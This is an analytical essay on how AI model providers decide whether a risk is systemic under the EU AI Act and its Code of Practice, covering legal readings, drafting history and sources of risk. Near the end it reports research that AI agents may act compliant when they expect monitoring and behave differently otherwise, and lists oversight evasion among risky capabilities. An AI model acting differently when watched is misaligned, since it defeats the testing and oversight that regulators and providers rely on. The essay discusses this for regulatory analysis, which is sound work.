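# Judging whether an AI risk is systemic under the EU AI Act: intent, novelty, speed of onset and source

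## What the EU rules ask of providers of advanced AI models

In European Union law, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced AI models. The term comes from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since 1 August 2024. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission calls the Act the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Companies that develop the most advanced models must find out which systemic risks their models pose, reduce those risks and account for the result to a regulator. The Act defines systemic risk but gives no formula for applying the definition, so a company has to use judgement. It may want to ask who intends the harm, how new it is, how quickly it would arrive and where it would come from.

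Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. The rules for these systems depend on their use. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on others and leaves many almost unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A model's provider is the company or other body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A hospital that buys a chatbot built on such a model is not the model's provider. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of these models.

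Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under Article 55 of the *EU AI Act*, providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The duty to assess covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, so it begins before launch.

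Article 55 is short and does not explain how to carry out the assessment. Independent experts appointed by the Commission provided instructions in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is for providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

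Signing the Code proves little by itself because a signature only records a promise to follow it. Keeping that promise doesn't guarantee compliance either, as the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 55(2), a legal presumption of conformity comes only from following European harmonised standards, which are technical norms that standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and needs to demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

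### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

A provider has to decide whether the rules cover its model, whether a particular risk from that model is systemic, and whether that risk is acceptable. Public debate about AI often treats these as one question.

Suppose a company trains a very large model. The amount of computation puts the model in scope before the company has identified any harms. The company then lists what could go wrong. The model might help criminals break into hospital networks across Europe, and it might invent quotations in school essays. Large-scale intrusion into hospitals is a systemic risk under the Code, but fake quotations very probably are not. The company then tests the model, finds that its safeguards hold up against determined attackers, and decides that the remaining cyber risk is low enough to release the model. The risk is still systemic even though the company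 has judged it acceptable, and the company has to keep monitoring it.

Intent, novelty, speed of onset and source are relevant to whether a risk is systemic. None of them brings a model within the scope of the rules or, on its own, makes a risk unacceptable.

### Which models are in scope

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the current rule, under which a model can be classed as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because these are hard to measure directly, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from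 a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, autonomy, access to tools and number of business users.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it, so a company planning a large training run may have to give notice before the run ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), summarising the Commission's guidelines, adds that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model stays in the class. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII must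 wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

A provider cannot show that a model presents no systemic risks without some view of what a systemic risk is. The test for individual risks therefore matters here even to a company hoping to avoid the whole regime.

The compute threshold may not pick out the most advanced models well. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Their proposed remedies included a higher threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption and thresholds based on capabilities. If those estimates are right, a growing share of providers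 in scope will have models well behind the best, and their main task will be deciding which of their risks are systemic.

### Which risks are systemic

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk, in brief, as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Measure 2.1 of the Code turns that definition into a procedure called systemic risk identification.

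The provider begins with a long list of candidates. Samwald and colleagues set out five types of risk from which to draw them:

- risks to public health
- risks to safety
- risks to public security
- risks to fundamental rights
- risks to society as a whole

The types overlap, and the examples beneath them are broad enough to cover almost any serious complaint about AI. The examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harm to animals, economic insecurity, concentration of power and non-consensual sexual images. When compiling the list, the provider has to consider general evidence (research literature, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts), what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. Near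 misses also count as evidence, so a provider should not wait for a harm to happen before listing it.

Next the provider analyses the relevant characteristics of each candidate risk, "such as" its nature and its sources. For nature, an appendix lists three essential characteristics, taken from Article 3(65), and six contributing ones, including how quickly a risk can materialise. Another appendix covers sources, meaning the capabilities, tendencies and circumstances from which a risk might arise. Neither intent nor novelty is among the nine characteristics, but a provider may still consider them, because the words "such as" leave the list open.

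The provider uses that analysis to identify which candidates are systemic, but the Code has no score, no minimum number of characteristics and no rule for a risk that meets some of them strongly and others hardly at all. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories have agreed to interpret it in good faith in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition in Article 3(65). They also recognise a precautionary principle, under which they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Both provisions favour considering how large a harm could become, but two careful companies could still apply them to the same risk and reach different answers.

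Whatever the analysis shows, the provider then adds the four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must treat as systemic:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors to obtain |
| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
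| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers |

A signatory cannot drop chemical weapons from the list just because its model is poor at chemistry. It accounts for that weakness later, when it estimates how probable and severe the harm is.

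Weighing therefore matters mainly for risks outside these four, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, discrimination in hiring, or disruption of the labour market. The drafters have already done the weighing for biological weapons. Some judgement remains at the edges of the four, since "large-scale", "sophisticated" and "high-stakes" are matters of degree. A model that helps one swindler write better emails falls short of strategically distorting a population's beliefs, and a provider has to decide how many swindlers, with how much automation, would amount to that.

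The risks beyond the four specified ones also deserve serious attention. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that enforcement was about to begin, it named the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports them as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Threats to fundamental rights are one of the five broad types of risk and are not among the four specified risks. The announcement does not change the legal test, but a provider that assessed only the four specified risks would have trouble explaining why.

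### What follows once a risk counts as systemic

For each risk classed as systemic, the provider must write scenarios describing how the harm might happen. It then gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, tests the model, traces the pathways to harm and estimates probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a verbal grade such as "moderate" or "critical". The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and testing methods. Outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified.

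The provider only then decides, under Measure 4.1, whether the risk is acceptable. It defines tiers of risk in terms of what the model can do, such as "gives an amateur substantial help with a known pathogen". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe capabilities the model has not yet reached. The provider justifies in advance why staying within a given tier is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, the provider may use different criteria if tiers do not suit it. This is sensible because some of these risks, such as concentration of power, have no good capability scale.

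If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary and to add safeguards. The provider must then repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision.

The provider reports all this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, due before the model goes on the market. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, the results of the relevant evaluations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also describe how the provider identified systemic risks among the five types.

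The Code does not expressly require a Model Report to list the risks a provider considered and rejected, with reasons. However, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment and to give it to the AI Office on request. A provider that leaves a risk off its list should expect to defend the omission. The Code's requirements for scenarios, dedicated tests, estimates and acceptance criteria will also not apply to that risk, because they cover only the risks the provider has identified. Later incidents and monitoring can bring the risk to the provider's attention, but the model may be widely used by then. Other laws still apply in the meantime. For example, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images are banned outright from December 2026, regardless of how a model provider has classified the risk.

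### The rules in late 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that make intimate images without consent, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The compute threshold is still 10^25 operations in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July. The Code on the Commission's website is still the July 2025 version, although its drafters had recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years.

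Alongside the Code, the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain when a model is general-purpose and when it belongs to the class with systemic risk. To find out whether a particular harm is systemic, a provider has to use Article 3(65) and the Code's appendices instead.

The Commission lists twenty-one organisations as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code more consistently.

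Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties through the AI Office. It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

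The AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) regards this in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* as the first public mention of recall in connection with specific incidents.

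Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays press reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made to their risk assessments. In the same month, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as those on compute use and evaluation results. Risk identification has the same problem, because the provider draws up the list of systemic risks and the AI Office sees it afterwards.

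## The test for a systemic risk: three conditions and six further characteristics

Whether a harm belongs on a provider's list of systemic risks depends on one sentence of law, Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The sentence has four parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact comes either from the models' reach or from negative effects, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.
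- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Samwald and colleagues treated the two grounds in the third part as belonging to the second, which gave the Code its three essential characteristics: specificity, market impact and propagation. None of them has a numerical threshold. Article 3(65) can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. Christoph Winter, who edits a new scholarly commentary on this part of the Act, said the same of many of the most consequential provisions in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

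### "Specific to" the high-impact capabilities

This phrase can exclude more risks than any other part of the definition. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact" capabilities only by comparison with those of the most advanced models, so a capability can qualify before it has had any consequences. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because its only standard is whatever the best models can do at the time.

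Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, work through three ways of reading "specific to".

On the strictest reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models only if weaker models don't pose that category of risk at all. Almost no risk would pass this test, since older models already help people with hacking and disinformation. Even cyber offence would fail, yet the Code requires every signatory to treat it as systemic, so a signatory can't sensibly apply this reading to the other risks on its list.

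A more moderate reading compares levels of risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If that combination is significantly worse with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones, the risk is specific to the most advanced models. For example, older models may offer a would-be bioterrorist some help, but the risk still qualifies if the newest models offer much more. This reading fits recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. It also fits the Code's descriptions of chemical, biological and cyber risks, which refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". Its drawback is that it excludes even a very harmful risk if older models create it to about the same degree.

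Under the broadest reading, a capability counts if the most advanced models have it, even if weaker models have it too. Ordinary text and image generation would then count, and so could the risks that come with them, such as large-scale discrimination or the mass production of invented facts. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the present law doesn't support this reading. The Code's list of capabilities mostly covers more specialised ones, such as offensive cyber skills. The Commission's guidelines assume that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models. Article 51 ties such capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. Hacker and colleagues therefore settle on the level reading. This conclusion deserves some extra weight because they would prefer a more open definition.

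The chairs who led the drafting of the Code also read the phrase narrowly. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They also asked the Commission to announce, as an enforcement priority, that the duties apply only to risks of this kind. This was the chairs' request, not the Commission's own position. They did not say how much worse a risk has to be at the frontier.

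Several of the politicians who negotiated the Act disagree with them. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission's vice-president that capability and reach determine which models are in scope. They argued that once a model is in scope, its provider must assess the risks it poses to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and that those risks "do not need further narrowing on severity or significance". They said the draft Code confused the test for models with the test for risks. They relied on recital 110, which gives discriminatory content, harmful bias and disinformation as examples of systemic risk. They also compared the Act to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which a platform's size triggers a duty to assess a list of risks.

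The eight signers know what they meant to enact, and recital 110 supports them. But the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" appears in the definition of systemic risk as well as in the scheme for classifying models. The letter quotes only a later part of that definition, and its reading would make the opening words redundant. The analogy with platforms is also weak here because, as Hacker and colleagues observe, the Digital Services Act doesn't restrict systemic risk to the "most advanced" platforms. Hacker and colleagues want the legislature to separate the two tests in future, which implies that the current text joins them.

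Other critics wanted more attention to scale. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that providers should not tie risk identification strictly to novel capabilities, because widely used models amplify existing risks. The level reading can accommodate much of this criticism, because an old harm passes if the most advanced models make it substantially worse.

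### Fraud emails that an older model writes equally well

Suppose a new frontier model writes persuasive fraud emails in every EU language, and a free model from two years ago writes them equally well. Criminals using the old model cheat 1,000 people a month out of €2,000 each, a total of €2 million. If they switch to the new model and cheat the same number of people, the monthly loss is still €2 million.

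The risk isn't systemic under the category reading, because weaker models already pose it. It isn't systemic under the level reading either, because the new model adds nothing, and a monthly loss of €200 million wouldn't change that. Under the generous reading, the risk passes the first condition, because the frontier model can write text. The provider would then have to ask whether fraud on this scale significantly affects the Union market and can spread, and it could well do both. The negotiators' approach would probably also keep the risk on the list, as a matter of economic security.

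The result changes if the frontier model can do more than write the emails. It might also find the victims, keep up thousands of conversations for weeks, imitate relatives' voices and adjust its story when someone becomes suspicious. If 20,000 people a month now lose €2,000 each, the monthly loss rises to €40 million. The older model couldn't have run that operation, so the risk is specific to frontier capabilities under the level reading, even though fraud is old and each email is no better than before.

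A provider can therefore influence the answer by how it describes the risk. A risk described as "writing fraud emails" fails, while one described as "running fraud campaigns" may pass. The fair comparison is between what criminals could realistically achieve with each model, including the tools and automation they would use. This comparison measures a form of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, with less advanced models as the baseline. The Act doesn't specify how old or weak the baseline model should be, and the result may change as older models improve.

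In March 2025, civil society groups involved in the drafting raised scams as an example in CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025), quoting an international scientific report that lists scams among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. This is a good reason to act against scams, but it doesn't settle whether they are systemic. Evidence that weaker models were already causing the harm can even count against specificity, unless newer models have made it worse.

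Large-scale fraud also nearly counted as a systemic risk automatically. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) named it as an example of harmful manipulation. The final Code no longer mentions fraud there. A large enough campaign might still fit the final wording, which covers the strategic distortion of behaviour by targeting large populations, but a provider now has to argue that it does.

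### "A significant impact on the Union market"

Hacker and colleagues reject a narrow reading of this condition, under which it concerns only economic and commercial interests. They name nobody who defends this reading, but say it could arise because the EU adopted the Act partly under its power to harmonise the internal market, and because the Act grew out of product-safety law. Most catastrophes would still meet the condition on this reading, since an epidemic or an attack on the power grid disrupts trade. Harms to dignity or democracy would meet it less easily. For example, the spread of sexual images made without consent can ruin many lives without noticeably affecting prices or output.

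Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, which treats the Union market as a legal order that includes rights, so that serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. They point out that Article 3(65) refers to market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, and that protecting those rights is among the Act's aims. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive, because the provider still has to show an effect on the market as well as on rights. The broad reading still seems better, because the narrow one would give the words "fundamental rights" very little effect.

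The Code doesn't resolve this. The December 2024 draft referred to "significant impact", and the March 2025 draft referred to harm with "large-scale negative effects". Neither list of considerations mentioned the Union market. The final version restored the Act's phrase without defining it.

"Significant" has no threshold either. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by the legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds "significant" and "high-impact" unclear and repetitive. According to the summary, the terms permit two interpretations of systemic risk and raise difficulties about where the risk originates and how far it affects the internal market. The summary warns that a provider might concede that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic. That is a realistic worry, though such a provider would not always be acting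 in bad faith, because on the level reading equally effective fraud emails are a significant risk that isn't systemic.

### Reach or negative effects

The Act gives two alternative grounds for the market impact, the first of which is reach. Read broadly, this ground requires no harm to health, safety or rights. If thousands of companies build their products on one model and it fails, those products could all stop working at once. In December 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included such "single points of failures" among the risks to consider. These arise when a whole system depends on a few models.

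On a narrower view, reach explains how a frontier risk affects the market but can't make an ordinary risk systemic. This follows from the drafting chairs' emphasis on specificity, since the breakdown of a popular but mediocre model has little to do with advanced capabilities. The sentence structure supports this view, because reach is an alternative to negative effects, not to specificity. A provider could still argue that companies rely on its model so heavily because of what only the most advanced models can do, which would mean that at least some failures count as systemic risks.

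Annex XIII of the Act, which is used to classify models, treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. A provider might also use the figure as a rough indication of reach when it assesses a risk, but the Act doesn't prescribe this.

The second ground, negative effects, covers harms that have happened and harms that are "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider has to consider a risk before anyone is harmed. A company could read "reasonably foreseeable" narrowly, counting only harms that existing evidence makes likely, or broadly, counting any credible route to serious damage. The Code's precautionary principle supports the broader reading where the science is incomplete.

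### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

The value chain runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. Hacker and colleagues call the propagation in Article 3(65) "vertical", from the model into the services built on it. They contrast it with the "horizontal" spread of harmful material among users of a social network, which the Digital Services Act addresses.

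The strict version of the vertical reading covers defects that products inherit from the model they are built on. If a model systematically underrates job applicants with foreign names, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same. A looser version would include any large-scale harm made possible by the model's wide availability, such as attacks by many unconnected criminals.

Biological weapons are a hard case for the strict reading. The Code always treats this risk as systemic, even though one group might use one chatbot to make a pathogen, which would then spread by infection and not through software products. The most natural explanation is that the dangerous capability travels along the value chain into every product that contains the model, and the harm can then occur wherever someone uses it. This reads the condition fairly loosely, since the Code refers to the propagation of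 the "impact" and not of the capability. Because the condition includes the words "can be", a provider also has to consider the potential for spread even if only a few customers have the model today.

### Did fundamental rights lose their place?

Biased recruitment tools meet the propagation condition more clearly than biological weapons do, but discrimination isn't one of the four specified systemic risks. It was on the equivalent list in the November and December 2024 drafts. In March 2025 the drafters removed it and placed risks to fundamental rights in a separate list of risks "for potential consideration".

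The drafters explained in the third draft that they made this change to focus the main list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better.

The negotiators responded angrily that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said was never the intention. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". Carey also sees this as a demotion, and as a sign that companies will limit systemic risk to what they can quantify and model technically.

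These criticisms describe the March draft better than the final Code. Since July 2025, signatories have had to compile their list of possible systemic risks from five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the Code's list of dangerous capabilities. Considering these risks is no longer optional, but classing them as systemic still depends on the provider's analysis. Hacker and colleagues call the omission of these risks from the four specified ones a significant gap, and doubt that providers and the AI Office will give discrimination much attention in practice.

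The specificity condition makes that doubt reasonable. Discriminatory bias is a tendency of a model, not an advanced skill, and a newer model may be less biased than an older one. A provider applying the level reading could therefore drop the risk, but it should first ask whether employers and banks would hand over more decisions to the newer model because it is more capable. A smaller bias applied to many more people can do more harm, in which case the greater capability has raised the risk.

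### The six contributing characteristics

The Code supplements the three essential characteristics with six contributing ones:

- capability-dependent: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier
- reach-dependent: the risk grows as the model reaches more people or businesses
- high velocity: the risk can turn into harm quickly, possibly before safeguards can respond
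- compounding or cascading: the risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions
- difficult or impossible to reverse: the harm is permanent, or repairing it takes extraordinary effort, money or time
- asymmetric impact: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

Samwald and colleagues write that all these considerations "inform" the identification of systemic risks, but the essential and contributing characteristics cannot have the same force. The essential characteristics repeat conditions in the Act, which a voluntary code cannot waive, while the drafters added the contributing characteristics themselves. A slow, reversible risk is therefore systemic if it meets every condition of Article 3(65), and a risk with all six contributing characteristics is not systemic if it fails one of those conditions.

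The contributing characteristics are most useful where the conditions are vague. A provider unsure whether an impact is "significant" can ask whether the harm would cascade into other sectors or be impossible to undo. This fits the instruction to interpret the appendix, when in doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm. The drafters didn't describe the characteristics this way, but this reading gives them a purpose without making them extra conditions.

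The Code gives the six characteristics no weights, sets no minimum number and has no rule for conflicts between them. Simply counting how many apply would be a mistake, because some of them overlap. "Capability-dependent" covers much of the same ground as "specific to high-impact capabilities", so a provider that counts both may be counting one fact twice. Others describe different kinds of danger. Emotional dependence on chatbots is reach-dependent, because it grows with the number of users and no small group triggers it. A biological attack is asymmetric, because it needs only one small group, but this doesn't make it inherently more or less systemic than a reach-dependent risk.

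Carey found a similar gap in Annex XIII, which lists indicators for classifying models but doesn't explain how to weigh them against each other. Carey's larger complaint is that the Act leaves the companies that create systemic risk to define it. This is only partly right about how the Code was written. Independent experts wrote it, though companies took part in consultations and workshops alongside civil society and academics. The criticism applies more strongly to how the Code works now, since each provider is the first to apply these open-ended terms to its own model.

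### How the list changed between drafts

The drafting chairs published three drafts before the final Code. Intent and novelty appear in the first list of characteristics but not in later ones.

| Version | Characteristics listed | Intent and novelty | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Eight dimensions: origin, actors, intent, novelty, probability-severity ratio, velocity, visibility, course of events | Both listed | Gradual, sudden or continuously changing |
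| Second draft, December 2024 | From the Act: specificity and significant impact, through reach or negative effects. From the nature of the risk: high velocity, compounding or cascading, irreversibility, asymmetric impact. Practical: coverage in international frameworks, whether providers can assess the risk, established practice | Neither listed | High velocity only |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Six considerations: specificity, significant impact, high velocity, compounding or cascading, difficulty of reversal, asymmetric impact | Neither listed | High velocity only |
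| Final Code, July 2025 | Three essential characteristics and six contributing ones | Neither listed | High velocity only |

The first draft of the code treats intent and novelty as neutral descriptions of a risk, so the table isn't evidence that the drafters tried them as criteria and rejected them. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) calls its eight dimensions "key attributes of risks that influence how these may be assessed and mitigated". Every risk is either intentional or unintentional, and either precedented or unprecedented, and the draft didn't suggest that one answer made a risk more systemic than the other. In the same part of the draft, the chairs asked readers which criteria should define a systemic risk, which suggests they didn't think the eight dimensions already did so.

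The second draft lists features that count in favour of calling a risk systemic. This explains why its entry on speed changed from "velocity", a scale with three settings, to "high velocity", one end of that scale. Intent and novelty have no equally obvious end to choose, because an intentional attack isn't clearly more systemic than an accident, and a familiar danger can be as large as a new one.

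That is a plausible reason for the deletion, but the drafters never gave it. In their note on the changes to this part of the second draft, they said they had added the considerations they used to build their list of risks and clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. In March 2025 they explained that they had removed the practical considerations because these might change over time and depend on the signatory. Neither explanation mentions intent or novelty, nor does the chairs' statement of July 2025.

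In a note added to the second draft, the AI Office said that systemic risk is a fundamental notion of the Act and needs interpretation "in a uniform manner across all providers, beyond Signatories of the Code". Some of the considerations, it suggested, might therefore belong in AI Office guidelines rather than the Code. The final Code stays closer to the Act than the earlier drafts. It restores the references to the Union market and to propagation along the value chain, which were missing from the lists of considerations in the second and third drafts. The note may have influenced this, though no published statement says so. It can't have caused the removal of intent and novelty, because the drafters had already dropped both from the second draft's list.

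The note limits what anyone can infer from the deletion. The Act defines systemic risk, and the definition has to be the same for companies that never signed the Code, so the drafters could not change it by shortening a list. Intent and novelty also remain relevant. All three drafts kept a principle that measures might need to distinguish intentional from unintentional risks, and the final Code still lists malicious actors' motivation as a possible source of risk. A provider may consider either factor where it helps to show how likely, severe or specific to the frontier a harm is, but it can't remove a risk from its list merely because nobody intends the harm or something similar has happened before.

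## Where a risk comes from: capabilities, tendencies and circumstances

Samwald and colleagues define a source as a factor that, alone or combined with others, "might give rise to systemic risk". Their Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways), and 13 affordances and other circumstances. An affordance is something the model's set-up lets it do, such as sending emails through a connected mail account. Providers can add to the list.

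### A source is different from a risk

Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. That skill is a source of risk. The risk is that criminals use the skill to shut down hospitals, and that harm has some probability and some severity. The type of risk describes what would be harmed, in this case public health and public security. The same skill could also help someone steal a company's designs, so one source can contribute to several risks.

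The first draft of the Code included an "origin" label, with model capabilities and model distribution as examples. This label overlapped with the draft's much longer list of sources.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains why a capability isn't itself a risk. Many of the listed capabilities are important for beneficial uses, and a model can have them without posing a systemic risk. For example, a hospital's security staff can use a tool that finds flaws to protect its systems. The second draft removed the word "dangerous" from the headings. It also stopped treating automated AI research as a systemic risk in its own right, as the first draft had, and listed it as a capability that could contribute to a loss of human oversight. This was an improvement, because faster AI research does harm only through what it leads to. The distinction also means that a provider can't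 go through the list of capabilities, note which ones its model has, and present those as its list of risks.

### Capabilities

The listed capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning and the ability to evade human oversight. Evidence of these capabilities comes mainly from tests. Samwald and colleagues mention question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help.

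One clear success shows that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have written poor instructions or left out tools that a determined user would add. The Code therefore requires "elicitation", meaning technical work to bring out the most a model can do. Tests can also overstate a capability if the answers were in the training data.

Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are a poor guide to the most dangerous capabilities. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capability or propensity each one tests. Their list of capabilities and propensities was slightly shorter than the final Code's. They first compared the model's labels with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. They found 31 questions on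 offensive cyber skills, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and none on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research.

The totals for whole risks can mislead. Prandi and colleagues count 171,846 questions, or 88.2 per cent, as bearing on harmful manipulation, because they include questions about invented facts and social bias. Only 642 of these test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The study shows that good results on popular benchmarks would leave much of the Code's list unexamined. Other tests may cover some of these gaps, since the study left out coding benchmarks and the tests that AI companies build for dangerous capabilities.

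The provider has the most control over capabilities. It can filter the training data, limit access to vetted users or train the model to refuse certain requests, although a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Capabilities can grow after release, when users train the model further or combine it with better software. Once people have downloaded a model, the provider can't take back their copies.

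### Propensities

A propensity concerns how often a model does something. The Code's examples include discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up and "lawlessness", meaning behaviour without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legally protected interests. Testers need many trials in realistic conditions to measure how often such behaviour occurs. If a model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks will probably miss it, but the same model would take 2,000 harmful actions a day if it handled 20 million tasks.

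A large sample won't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research indicating that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently otherwise. Under the Code, a model's ability to recognise an evaluation is a capability, so a provider has to investigate that ability before relying on behavioural tests.

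Tests may also cover only part of a tendency. In Prandi and colleagues' sample, a single benchmark called BBQ supplied 96.4 per cent of the questions on discriminatory bias. It covers nine protected characteristics, from a mainly Western point of view. A model could do well on it and still treat people unfairly because of a combination of characteristics, or in a professional setting that BBQ doesn't include.

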